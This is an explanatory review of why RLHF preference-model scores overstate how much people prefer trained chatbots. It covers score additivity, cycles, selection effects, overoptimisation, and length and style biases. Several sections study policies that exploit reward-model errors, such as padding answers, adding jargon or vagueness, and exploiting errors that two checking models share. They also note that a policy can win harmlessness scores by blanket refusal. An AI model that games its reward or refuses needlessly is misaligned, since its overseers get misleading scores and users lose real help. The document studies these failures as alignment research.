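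A developer who wants to know how much people will like a chatbot can still call the forecast wrong, even if the preference model judged each held-out response correctly. Users have conversations with chatbots, and in the example the score overestimated the win rate in conversations by 13 percentage points, or 156 Elo points. A developer who relied on the score would overstate the benefit of training by that amount.

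If the conversations are the cause, the developer could improve the forecast by scoring responses from more realistic conversations. A simulated user like Gao, Zhan and colleagues' could provide these with little effort. A language model would play the user in whole conversations with each snapshot, and the developer would score the snapshot's responses. The forecast's accuracy would then depend on whether the simulated user's requests resemble those of real people.

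The live test also differs from ordinary use. Most people talk to one chatbot at a time, so a weak chatbot continues from its own responses rather than a stronger rival's. If inheriting better responses helps weak chatbots as much as the shared-history argument implies, people would prefer the better chatbot more strongly in ordinary use than in the live test. The live test would then underestimate the better chatbot's lead, which would explain part of the gap.

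## Scores that do not add up as the cause

Bai and colleagues also questioned whether differences between scores add up. In their example, a preference model scores response A 2 units above response B, and B 2 units above response C. Both differences may be well calibrated, meaning that people choose the higher-scored response in each pair 88% of the time. A then scores 4 units above C, which implies that people will choose A over C 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues warned that this prediction may be wrong, and said they would expect a difference of less than 4.

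A late snapshot can score far above the original chatbot, and a preference model may have been trained on few human comparisons between answers that far apart. Its estimate of the whole gap then depends on adding up smaller gaps. If the sum exceeds the real gap, the naive prediction is too high even though the preference model was right about each smaller gap.

### Additivity without cycles

Bai and colleagues' example is about additivity, although they describe the problem as scores that may not be transitive. Transitivity only requires that people who prefer A to B and B to C also prefer A to C, so any win rate above 50% for A over C satisfies it. For the scores to add up in their example, that win rate must be exactly 98%. If people choose A over C 94% of the time, their preferences are still transitive, but A leads C by only 2.8 units.

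*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) shows how badly a single rating can fail in such cases. In its three-player example, the best player beats each of the others with the same probability, and the middle player beats the weakest with a different probability. Suppose chatbot A beats both B and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. A is the best chatbot because it wins both of its match-ups. But if each pair meets 100 times, A wins 120 comparisons and B wins 135, because B beats C so often. The best-fitting Elo scores are about 235 for B, 196 for A and 0 for C. With those scores, A would be expected to beat B only 44% of the time.

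To handle such cases, Bertrand and colleagues give each player a second number, called consistency. In the transitive case, their formula multiplies the difference in strength by both players' consistencies before converting it into a win rate. A highly consistent player more reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. On average across a collection of games, this method predicted unseen match-ups better than Elo. The improvement was larger in games with strong cycles, such as Kuhn poker, so it doesn't measure the effect of scores failing to add up alone.

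They also analysed 4.7 million online chess games and 1.7 million games of StarCraft II. For chess, the method recovered a fully transitive order once they kept only pairs of players who had met more than 80 times. StarCraft looked less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games. These results make it plausible that human preferences between chatbots are transitive without being additive, but they don't show whether a combined lead should be larger or smaller than the sum of its parts.

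### Whether the combined lead should be smaller

The answer depends on how people make mistakes. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) assumes that a language model picks at random in a fixed share of comparisons and follows the Bradley-Terry formula in the rest. If crowdworkers did the same and picked at random 10% of the time, even the best possible response would lose 5% of its comparisons.

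To win 88% of all comparisons despite the random picks, A must win 92% of the ones workers actually judge, a lead of about 2.5 units. B has the same lead over C, so A leads C by about 5 units among judged comparisons and wins 99% of them. Including the random picks lowers A's win rate over C to 94%, a lead of 2.8 units.

Thurstone's 1927 model gives the opposite result. It assumes that each response's appeal varies between judgements along a bell curve, and that the judge picks whichever response appeals more at that moment. A win rate of 88% then corresponds to a lead of 1.18 standard deviations. Two such leads add up to 2.36 standard deviations, or a win rate of 99.1%, which is a lead of 4.7 in a preference model's units.

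The table shows the results of this arithmetic. In every row, A beats B and B beats C 88% of the time.

| Assumption about mistakes | A beats C | Lead in score | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 98.2% | 4.0 | 695 |
| Bradley-Terry with 5% random picks | 96.4% | 3.3 | 569 |
| Bradley-Terry with 10% random picks | 94.4% | 2.8 | 490 |
| Thurstone's bell curve | 99.1% | 4.7 | 813 |

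Bai and colleagues' expectation is therefore reasonable if some picks are random, but it doesn't follow from the use of a single scale. Their reliability curves are a partial check for random picks. If 10% of picks were random, no response could win more than 95% of the time, so the curve would fall below the Bradley-Terry line at leads of more than about 3 units. The helpfulness curves lay very close to the line, which is evidence against a large share of random picks wherever the curves include leads of that size. But the curves describe ordinary test pairs, and a late snapshot's lead over the original chatbot could be larger than any lead in those pairs.

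### Evidence from votes on chatbots

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested whether leads add up, using 1.8 million votes from the website Chatbot Arena. For each pair of chatbots, they compared the lead in head-to-head votes with the lead implied by their results against shared opponents. If leads add up, the two should be equal on average.

For unrelated chatbots, the direct leads rose by 0.99 units for each unit of implied lead. This is evidence against a general tendency for combined leads to shrink, at least over the distances that separate chatbots on the website. The figure was slightly higher, at 1.08, among the most evenly matched fifth of unrelated pairs.

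Between two versions of the same model, however, the lead in head-to-head votes rose by 1.28 units for each unit of lead implied by results against shared opponents. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the votes in which people had a preference, a lead of 105 Elo points. Their results against shared opponents implied only 60.3%, or 73 points.

Bakshi and colleagues explain this with an old idea from the theory of choice. Two recordings of the same piece of music differ in only a few details, so listeners compare those details and mostly agree on which recording is better. A choice between one of the recordings and something quite different is more a matter of taste. In Thurstone's model, similar options share much of the random variation in their appeal, and whatever they share cancels out in the comparison. With s for average appeal, σ for the size of the variation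 and ρ for its correlation between the two options, the formula is

P(A beats B) = Φ((s(A) − s(B)) / (σ√(2(1 − ρ))))

where Φ converts a lead in standard deviations into a probability. A higher correlation makes the denominator smaller, so the same difference in appeal produces a more lopsided vote.

They also fitted a multiplier for each kind of relationship. A multiplier of 1.37 means that votes are as one-sided as the Bradley-Terry formula would predict for a lead 37% larger.

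| Relationship | Main data, ties dropped | Main data, ties as half wins | 2025 data, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes in one generation | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.17 |

The multiplier for versions is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.20 to 1.76, and it depends on how ties are treated. The analysis that drops ties is closer to the 2022 experiment, which left out undecided comparisons. The 2025 data contain far fewer votes, and their results for individual relationships are weaker but in the same direction.

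This could explain why a combined lead would fall short of 4. Neighbouring snapshots from one training run are near-copies, so people may distinguish them more sharply than they distinguish the first snapshot from the last. If the multiplier were 1.37 for neighbours and 1 for the first and last snapshots, two neighbouring leads of 2 units would combine into a lead of 2.9. But the first and last snapshots are still related, so their multiplier could be higher. If it were 1.12, the combined lead would be 3.3.

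The preference model's training data could cause a similar error. Bakshi and colleagues point out that such data include pairs of responses from a single model, which are the closest near-copies. A preference model that learned its scale from such pairs would exaggerate a late snapshot's lead over the original model, which is much less similar to it. If the multiplier of 1.37 applied here too, a predicted lead of 400 Elo points would really be 292.

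They present the extension to preference models as a hypothesis. Their data contain one rating per chatbot across all prompts, whereas a preference model scores individual responses to a given prompt. However, they found that votes in the 2025 data were more decisive between chatbots whose answers had similar wording. This makes the hypothesis more plausible for snapshots, but a direct test would need human comparisons of neighbouring and distant snapshots on the same prompts.

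### Who meets whom

The crowdworkers' Elo scores also assume that leads add up, so they can contain the same error as the naive prediction. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that if leads don't add up, the final Elo ratings depend on how often each pair of players meets. If A plays B and B plays C, but A never plays C, the ratings set A's lead over C to the sum of the other two leads.

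In the earlier example of three snapshots, people choose each snapshot over the previous one 75% of the time, but they choose the late one over the original only 80% of the time. If crowdworkers compare only neighbours, the late snapshot's rating is 382 points. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the rating is 298. If they compare only the late snapshot and the original, the rating is 241.

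A preference model that added up the two shorter leads would predict a lead of 382 points. This would overestimate the human rating by 141 points if workers compared the two end snapshots directly, but by nothing if they compared only neighbouring snapshots. How much non-additive leads contributed to the 2022 gap therefore depends partly on which snapshots Bai and colleagues had the workers compare.

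Adding more models to the middle of the range has a similar effect. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an invented example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52%, and A beats C 90%. Adding the first two leads would imply that A beats C only 57% of the time. With ten copies of B in the comparison, Elo predicts 63%, because the many comparisons with the copies of B outweigh the single direct match-up between A and C. Human ratings that include many intermediate snapshots could likewise give little information about the distance between the first and the last.

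Preference models have the same weakness, because they too fit scores to whichever pairs are in their data. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that with unlimited data, the best-fitting scores correctly predict how often each response wins on average against the responses in the training mix, even when leads don't add up. Predictions for individual pairs can still be wrong. In the example with three snapshots, the best-fitting ratings gave the late snapshot the correct average win rate of 77.5% against the other two. But they put its win rate at 85% against the original, instead of the true 80%, and at 70% against the other snapshot, instead of the true 75%.

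Munos and colleagues also prove that, if no set of scores can match people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on the mix of responses used to fit them. A preference model can therefore predict average win rates well on its training mix and still get a particular match-up wrong. As the policy trains, its responses also move away from the mix the scores were fitted to.

### Averaging scores before converting them

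The naive prediction can be too high even if all leads add up and the preference model is perfectly calibrated. It converts a mean score into a win rate, and because the win-rate curve flattens as scores rise, the result can be higher than the average of the win probabilities for individual choices.

Suppose the preference model's scores are correct, and the new chatbot's lead varies from prompt to prompt along a bell curve with a mean of 1 unit and a standard deviation of 2. Converting the mean gives 174 Elo points, or a win rate of 73%. But the new chatbot's response scores lower on 31% of prompts, and its large leads on other prompts cannot raise the win probability above 100%. The average win probability is only about 65%, or about 108 Elo points, so the naive prediction is 66 points too high.

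For a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, a close approximation to the lead that matches the average win probability is

m / √(1 + πs²/8)

A mean lead of 1 unit shrinks from 174 Elo points to about 147 when the standard deviation is 1, and to about 82 when it is 3. The proportion lost depends only on the spread, so at a standard deviation of 2, mean leads of 1 unit and 2 units both shrink by about 38%.

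This error has a predictable direction, unlike those caused by the assumptions about human mistakes. If the leads are spread symmetrically around a positive mean, converting the mean always overestimates the win rate. The spread also includes differences between responses to the same prompt, since a chatbot can answer well on one attempt and poorly on the next. A policy that improves greatly on some requests and slightly on others will have a wider spread than one that improves evenly.

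If the leads are spread unevenly, the mean score can even favour the model that people prefer less often. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose scores are 0, 0.69 and 2.20. One policy writes the worst response two thirds of the time and the best one third of the time, for a mean score of 0.73. Another always writes the middle response and scores 0.69, yet people would prefer it in 50 of 99 comparisons. The margin is tiny, but the reversal comes entirely from averaging the scores, because the human choices in this example follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

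Bai and colleagues do not list this error among their three causes, and its size in their experiment depends on how widely the leads varied. Switching from scores to rankings changed little, but that test is too imperfect to rule out the error. A developer can easily avoid the error by giving both chatbots the same prompts, converting each difference in score into a win probability, and averaging those probabilities.

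### Cycles

In a true cycle, people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No single scale can represent this, even approximately, since one of the three must have the lowest score. Individual people don't need to be inconsistent for a cycle to appear. The philosopher Condorcet described how a group's majority preferences can form a cycle although every member ranks the options consistently. Munos and colleagues give a version with three responses and three people:

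| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | A | B | C |

People 1 and 3 prefer A to B, people 2 and 3 prefer B to C, and people 1 and 2 prefer C to A. Each response therefore beats one of the others 67% of the time and loses to the other 67% of the time. A preference model trained on these choices can learn only the pooled percentages, unless the data show who made each choice.

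Pooling criteria can have the same effect. If the rows of the table stood for accuracy, brevity and friendliness instead of people, a single crowdworker who judged different responses by different criteria could produce the same cycle.

Whole chatbots can form a cycle even if a single judge applies a single standard. In another example from Munos and colleagues, one policy writes responses of quality 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, another writes 1, 6 or 8, and a third writes 3, 5 or 7. The judge always picks the better response. The first policy beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in 5 of 9 comparisons. All three have a mean quality of 5, so comparing their means would not show the cycle.

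In a balanced cycle, Elo gives every player the same rating and predicts a 50% win rate for each pair, as Lanctot and colleagues explain for rock, paper, scissors. In the example with three people, each prediction would be off by 17 percentage points. Adding A's lead over B to B's lead over C would give a larger error, because two 67% win rates imply that A beats C 80% of the time, when A wins only 33%.

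Cycles are still an unlikely explanation for the 2022 gap. Crowdworkers increasingly preferred the snapshots as training went on, which is the opposite of what a strong cycle between early and late snapshots would produce. Cycles also don't inherently favour the newer model. They make some leads too large and others too small, whereas the naive prediction was consistently too high.

### Cycles in real votes

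Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, tested whether any set of scores could fit votes from Chatbot Arena. The test adds A's lead over B, B's lead over C and C's lead over A. If each chatbot has a single score, the total for every such loop must be zero. Xing found that the totals differed from zero by more than sampling noise could explain.

Xing calls the leftover part of the votes cyclic, but it can arise without a cycle of preferences. In Bai and colleagues' example, a true lead of 2.8 for A over C would leave a total of 2 + 2 − 2.8 = 1.2, although everyone agrees that A is best and C is worst. The result is evidence that leads fail to add up, but it doesn't show that voters' preferences among chatbots form a cycle or that summed leads are usually too large.

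Xing suggests that voters have limited attention, so a large difference in quality can produce a close vote if the difference is hard to notice. For example, a fluent answer with a subtle factual error might do almost as well as a correct one but lose clearly to an answer whose advantages are easy to see. Bakshi and colleagues object that votes between chatbots that are hard to tell apart should then be less decisive, whereas they found more decisive votes between near-copies. Both explanations could be partly right, since some differences between similar answers are easy to spot.

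The practical effect of the misfit seems modest. Bakshi and colleagues found that plain Elo-style scores left the odds between related chatbots about 9% too close to even on held-out votes. Correcting this hardly changed the leaderboard order. They also tried more flexible models that can represent cycles, but these predicted the held-out votes almost no better than a single score per chatbot. If strong and stable cycles were common among these chatbots, the flexible models should have done noticeably better.

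These votes can't rule out cycles between individual responses. A chatbot's overall rating averages over many kinds of request, so a cycle among answers to medical questions could cancel out a different cycle among answers to coding questions. A preference model scores individual answers, so both cycles would affect it.

### Comparing two responses directly

A developer can avoid the single scale by training a model that reads both responses together and returns the probability that people will prefer one to the other. Munos and colleagues train a pairwise model like this. It can predict 88% for A over B, 88% for B over C and 94% for A over C, because its predictions don't have to match a single score for each response. It can also represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

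*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) compares an ordinary preference model, which gives each response one number, with a model that gives each response several. Both were trained on comparisons that contained cycles. The model with several numbers predicted the choices almost perfectly, far better than the ordinary one. This shows that such a model can learn cycles when they are present, but not how often cycles occur in ordinary human preferences.

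If responses have no scores, a chatbot can't simply be trained to raise its score. Munos and colleagues instead look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. During training, the current policy and a second policy each generate a response. The reward is the pairwise model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the current policy's response. In one version, the second policy is a blend of the current policy and the one that training started from.

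The approach can produce a different chatbot when people disagree. Munos and colleagues imagine three groups of almost equal size whose combined preferences form a cycle among three responses. Training against ordinary scores produces a policy that always gives the same response, and a slight change in one group's size can switch it to another. The Nash equilibrium gives each response about a third of the time and barely changes with the groups' sizes. The researchers argue that this better reflects the diversity of people's preferences.

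The method was tested on summarising text, but a large language model judged the summaries, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would prefer them.

To forecast how often people will prefer the late snapshot's responses to the original chatbot's, a developer can have a pairwise model compare the two responses to each prompt, then average the resulting probabilities. The developer doesn't have to add up leads across intermediate snapshots or convert a mean score. The forecast still depends on whether the model correctly predicts people's choices, and a pairwise model learns from the same kind of human choices as an ordinary preference model. If those choices include few comparisons between original and heavily trained chatbots, its predictions for such pairs could also be wrong.

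## Errors on optimised responses as the cause

If the preference model overrates some kinds of response, a policy trained against it will learn to produce more of them, and the policy's scores will rise faster than people's liking for its responses. Bai and colleagues call this a failure of robustness.

Their own calibration curves seem to count against this explanation. The helpfulness model was well calibrated on ordinary test data, and the model trained on both kinds of data was slightly underconfident. If a model understates how often people prefer the higher-scoring response in test data, one might expect it to do the same for responses from trained policies.

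### Why good calibration may not carry over

A calibration curve averages over the responses in the test set, so it can hide a serious error about a rare kind of response. Suppose a preference model overrates confident answers padded with invented detail. Among the test pairs for which it predicts 80%, a padded answer has the higher score in 2% of cases, and people choose those answers only 40% of the time. In the other 98%, people choose the higher-scored response 80% of the time, as predicted. The overall figure is 79.2%, so close to the predicted 80% that the model appears very well calibrated.

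Training against this model rewards the policy for padding its answers. If padded answers come to make up half of the higher-scored responses, people will choose the higher-scored response only 60% of the time, even though the preference model hasn't changed.

The curves also group pairs only by the difference between their two scores, so a pair scored 0 and 1 falls into the same group as a pair scored 5 and 6. If high-scoring pairs are rare in the test set, the curve will look good even if the model misjudges most of them. The curve is therefore least informative about pairs from a trained policy, whose responses mostly score high.

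Bai and colleagues reported significant failures as training pushed towards much higher scores. They also cited the curves as a sign that calibration worsens at higher scores, although a plot of score differences can't show this directly.

### The selection effect

Picking responses by their scores can cause an overestimate even if the errors in the scores are random. Gao and colleagues show this with a simple model in which a response's score S is its true quality X plus an independent error Z. A high score can come from high quality or from a positive error, and the highest-scoring responses usually have both.

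The expected quality at a given score follows from a regression of X on S. The slope is the covariance of X and S divided by the variance of S. Since X and Z are independent, the covariance of X with X + Z is Var(X), and the variance of S is Var(X) + Var(Z). If quality and error both follow bell curves and the error averages zero, then

E[X | S = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

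For example, let quality have a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 1/1.5, or two thirds. A response that scores 3 units above the mean is on average only 2 units above the mean in quality, and the remaining unit is error. Its score implies people will choose it over an average response 95% of the time, but its expected quality implies 88%. In Elo points, its lead over the average response is 347 instead of 521.

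The overestimate grows as selection becomes stricter. The table shows the formula's results for best-of-n sampling with the same variances, with score and quality measured from the mean.

| Responses drawn | Average score of the one chosen | Average quality of the one chosen | Overestimate in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.26 | 0.84 | 73 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 1.44 | 125 |
| 64 | 2.87 | 1.91 | 166 |

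Quality still improves with every increase in n, but by less than the score does. Gao and colleagues point out that if this were the only problem, more optimisation could never make responses worse. In their experiments it eventually made them worse, so at least one of the assumptions must fail.

### Scores that already allow for error

A well-calibrated preference model should not show this selection effect on responses similar to those in its training data. Exaggerating the differences between responses increases the training loss, so training shrinks the scores until they match people's choices. In the example, the response with a raw score of 3 would get a score of 2, because similar responses in the training data are on average only that good.

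In symbols, let T be the shrunken score, E[X | S]. Then

E[X | T = t] = t

Some responses with a score of 2 are really worth 1 and others are worth 3, but they average 2. Choosing the responses with the highest T no longer introduces a bias, because expected quality equals the score at every level.

The formula for T holds only for the mix of responses used to calculate the shrinkage. A calibrated model should therefore fail mainly when the policy writes responses that are rare or absent in that mix. Even best-of-n can select responses that are rare in it. In a test set of random pairs, only about one pair in 4,096 will have both responses in the top 1/64 of scores, so a test could easily miss poor calibration on such pairs.

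Gao and colleagues' results offer some support for this explanation. After their experiments, they rescaled each preference model's scores to fit held-out comparisons as closely as possible, which should have removed at least part of the simple selection effect. The rescaled scores still overestimated the gains, as measured by the large preference model that stood in for people.

### How a policy leaves the training data

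A reliable pattern in the training data can mislead a policy. For example, Gao and colleagues imagine data in which longer answers are always better. A preference model trained on that data may learn to reward length without limit, even though extra length stops helping at some point beyond the range of the data. Gao and colleagues had seen trained policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

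Rewarding length could also cause errors on answers whose lengths fall within the range of the training data. People may choose longer answers because those answers contain more information, in which case a preference model that rewards length will predict their choices well. But a policy can make an answer longer without adding information, and length then becomes a less reliable predictor of what people prefer.

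Reinforcement learning is more likely to break such links than best-of-n, which can only choose among responses the original model already writes. If the original model's long answers are usually informative, the long answer that best-of-n picks will probably be informative too. Reinforcement learning changes the model, so the trained model can produce answers that the original would almost never have written.

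### Rare errors under heavy selection

Best-of-n can still go wrong if n is very large. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge a preference model by its pairwise win-rate error. This is the share of response pairs that the preference model ranks differently from their true quality, where a pair counts as half an error if it is tied in only one of the two rankings. They define it on typical responses, which the original model writes before any selection.

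They prove that if this error is small and n is well chosen, best-of-n is an optimal way to achieve a high win rate. If n is too large, however, best-of-n increasingly selects responses that the preference model overrates.

A preference model that misorders few pairs can still make best-of-n select terrible responses. Suppose 0.5% of the original model's responses are terrible, and the preference model scores them above all the others but orders every other pair correctly. About 1% of random pairs contain one terrible and one ordinary response, so the preference model misorders about 1% of pairs. But best-of-n will show the user a terrible response whenever at least one of the n responses is terrible.

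| Responses drawn | Chance of showing a terrible response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 16 | 8% |
| 64 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

Sriraman and Block propose a version of best-of-n that penalises responses the original model was unlikely to write. They prove that its win rate, under an assumed true measure of quality, does not decline as n grows. The proof does not involve human judges.

Their error measure depends only on the order of the scores, which suits best-of-n but can't reveal an exaggerated win rate.

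### Signs of failure in the 2022 experiments

Bai and colleagues tested their preference models on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and found that accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They suggest this is because good responses are harder to tell apart and were less common in the training data. But two high-scoring responses also tend to have similar scores, and even a perfectly calibrated model is often wrong about close pairs. When the scores differ by 0.5 units, it should be right only 62% of the time. The drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the models overestimate how much people like the responses.

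The harmlessness scores that had climbed to the upper edge of the comparison data are more worrying. Bai and colleagues attribute them to how they collected the data. A policy could score well on harmlessness by just refusing, which is easy to learn. Crowdworkers picked the more harmful response at each turn, so their conversations rarely included a sophisticated answer to a harmful request. The preference model therefore learned what the policy should avoid, but little about what a really good answer looks like.

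This is weaker evidence about the helpfulness gap in the live test, because the helpfulness scores had stayed within the range of the data. But a response could score within that range and still be unlike the responses in the data, if it combined good content and overrated style in an unusual way.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained separate preference models on each half. They then trained policies against a model from one half and scored the policies' responses with models from the other. If a policy had improved in ways that people preferred in both halves of the data, its scores from the two models should have risen together.

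The preference model used for training and an independent preference model gave the policy similar average scores up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores. Bai and colleagues tested policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the scores eventually diverged for every size. They conclude that the policies had overoptimised, meaning that training had passed the point where higher scores reliably meant better responses.

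Bai and colleagues conclude that larger preference models are more robust. In another series of training runs, each policy trained against a preference model of its own size, and those trained against small preference models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter one.

The 150,000-sample figure doesn't apply directly to the policies in the live test. In the split experiment, Bai and colleagues limited responses to 32 tokens, compared with 128 for the final policies. They also trained each preference model on only half of the older data, which included no comparisons from policies trained by reinforcement learning.

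### Errors that two preference models share

An independent preference model is also an imperfect substitute for people. Bai and colleagues warn that the models trained on the two halves of the data may share errors, which the policy could exploit without making their scores diverge.

Suppose the error variance of 0.5 in the earlier example consists of 0.3 that both models share and 0.2 that is specific to each. If the policy finds a response that the training model scores 3 units above the mean, that score is expected to consist of 2 units of quality, 0.6 of shared error and 0.4 of error specific to the training model. The independent model will score the response 2.6 on average. The gap between the two scores would then be 0.4, which is less than half of the 1 unit by which the training model has overrated the response.

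The two models are likely to share errors. Both started from the same kind of language model, which Bai and colleagues first trained on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. Both then learned from the same group of crowdworkers judging similar responses. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) identifies the underlying language model as a source of bias. Splitting the human comparisons in half would not remove such a bias.

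The split can also exaggerate the problem. Each model learned from only half of the data, so the errors specific to it were probably larger than those of a model trained on all of it. The divergence shows that policies can exploit errors in a preference model, but it doesn't set an upper or lower limit on the gap between a preference model's judgments and human choices.

Bai and colleagues also give an example of a confident mistake that both models might well share. Someone asks how a US presidential election works. In one response, the assistant admits that it doesn't know and suggests searching online. In the other, it gives a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. Their preference models strongly preferred the fluent one. However, researchers wrote this text by hand, so it differed from the preference models' training responses, which all came from language models.

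This shows that good calibration on test data doesn't prevent large errors on unfamiliar text. But crowdworkers might have agreed with the preference models and chosen the fluent answer, since Bai and colleagues did not expect them to check facts carefully.

### Biases towards length and style

A bias contributes to the gap only if it is stronger in the preference model than in people. Stiennon and colleagues measured one such bias in their models for judging summaries. They had people improve summaries with the smallest possible edits, then checked how often their larger preference model and a separate group of people preferred the edited version.

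| Edits | Preference model | People |
|---|---|---|
| All improving edits | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| Edits that also shortened the summary | 62.6% | 76.4% |

Over all the edits, the preference model nearly matched human performance, but when the improvement made the summary shorter, the model fell almost 14 points behind humans. A developer who looked only at the first row would have missed this bias against shorter summaries.

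Stiennon and colleagues found that their policies had learned to write longer summaries. When they controlled for length, people's preference for these summaries over human-written ones fell by about 5 percentage points, but people still preferred the larger model's summaries about 65% of the time. So people liked the summaries partly because they were longer and partly because the policy had improved in other ways. In a separate test with an earlier preference model, heavy optimisation made the summaries worse, though length may not have been the reason.

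In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues extended this kind of test to five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the results to remove it. Both versions were rewrites, so they differed mainly in the feature under test. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority verdicts with the choices of four openly available preference models.

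On average, the preference models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. The rate was over 50% for jargon and vagueness, but about 15% for lists. The models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, but people usually liked lists too. The models' strong preference for lists therefore contributes much less to the gap than their preference for vague answers, which people dislike.

Bharadwaj and colleagues call this disagreement miscalibration, but it doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense, because even a calibrated model will often disagree with the majority of three judges when people are almost evenly divided on a pair. The direction of the disagreements is more informative. Across the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the choices of a strong preference model.

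They traced some of these preferences to the training data. When only one response in a pair contained jargon, the one with jargon was preferred 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. In ordinary responses, jargon may often accompany real expertise. The rewritten responses added jargon without the expertise, as a policy could if its training rewarded technical language.

To reduce the biases, the researchers trained the models further on pairs in which the exaggerated version was marked as worse. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and performance on RewardBench changed little.

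*RewardExplainer* (2026) searched for biases that researchers hadn't thought of in advance. It generated explanations for a preference model's scores on 50 pairs of responses, then reduced the explanations to six patterns that a policy might exploit, including redundant elaboration, polished or prestigious language, and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Training on data built from such patterns improved three preference models on two tests of bias. However, a policy might not exploit these patterns, and people might like some of them too.

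Correcting one bias can also push the policy towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a preference model and subtracted 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens in a response. The responses became shorter, but the policy expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the length penalty, training changed neither its confidence nor its accuracy.

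They also prove that no score on a fixed set of test responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that replaces the bias with another or makes the policy worse. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every test response. A correction changes what the policy writes, and the test set doesn't show how. Calibration curves have the same limitation.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that it worked. They recommend applying best-of-n or reinforcement learning to at least two models, then measuring the length, confidence and flattery of the responses. Their own training experiment showed that the policy's behaviour shifted, but it did not include human comparisons, so it does not show how the shift affected the gap between the preference model's scores and human ratings.

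### Whether fresh data closes the gap

The obvious remedy is to collect human comparisons of the new responses and retrain the preference model on them. Bai and colleagues believed that calibration and robustness deteriorated at high scores because there was too little data there, and their weekly refresh was meant to supply more. Since reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, they collected comparisons from several snapshots and rounds at once.

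According to the final preference model, response quality rose from the original chatbot to best-of-n and again to the trained policies. The model's accuracy fell over the same three sources, from 74% to 70% to 67%, possibly because the newer responses were closer in quality. If every pair had the same score difference, a perfectly calibrated model would be 74% accurate at a difference of 1.05 units and 67% accurate at 0.71. The fall in accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the refresh failed.

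To test whether the new data helped, Bai and colleagues trained two preference models on datasets of equal size. One dataset contained about 44,000 comparisons of the original chatbot's responses. The other had about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. They then trained a policy against each preference model with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy based on the mixed data, so the benefit came from the kind of data and not just the amount.

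This is good evidence that fresh data produces better policies. It is weaker evidence about the overestimate, because Bai and colleagues compared human ratings of the two policies with each other, not with the preference models' predictions. A policy can improve while its preference model still overestimates the improvement.

Gao and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect fresh data to fix only part of the problem. They assume that the pattern of overoptimisation stays the same in each round and that the total distance from the original model is fixed. Spreading the training over k rounds then raises the final quality by an amount proportional to ln k, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same improvement. In this analysis, fresh data reduces the damage from leaving the training distribution but does not reduce the selection effect.

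The second conclusion depends on the preference model not getting better at judging ordinary responses. In practice, more comparisons could make its errors smaller, and training would shrink its scores to allow for the errors that remain.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) directly tested four rounds of RLHF. They trained a policy with 410 million parameters against much smaller preference models, and used a preference model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. In each round, they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions, trained a new preference model and trained the policy against it.

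The gap between the small and large models' scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, heavy optimisation drove the large model's score below zero, but in later rounds the score stayed positive. For most methods, the gains levelled off after three rounds. A small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth round with every method.

It worked best to keep the comparisons from all earlier rounds and to restart the policy from the original model each time. Policies that continued from an overoptimised version had trouble recovering. Bai and colleagues had also kept their old data and, according to Wolf and colleagues, restarted their policies in every round. A poor choice of procedure is therefore unlikely to explain their remaining gap.

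The simulation may overstate how much fresh data helps when people provide the labels. The large preference model always labels a given pair the same way, whereas crowdworkers disagree and make mistakes. It may also share errors with the smaller models, a concern Gao and colleagues raise about their own similar setup. On the other hand, the models were tiny by current standards, and larger preference models gave better results in the same experiments.

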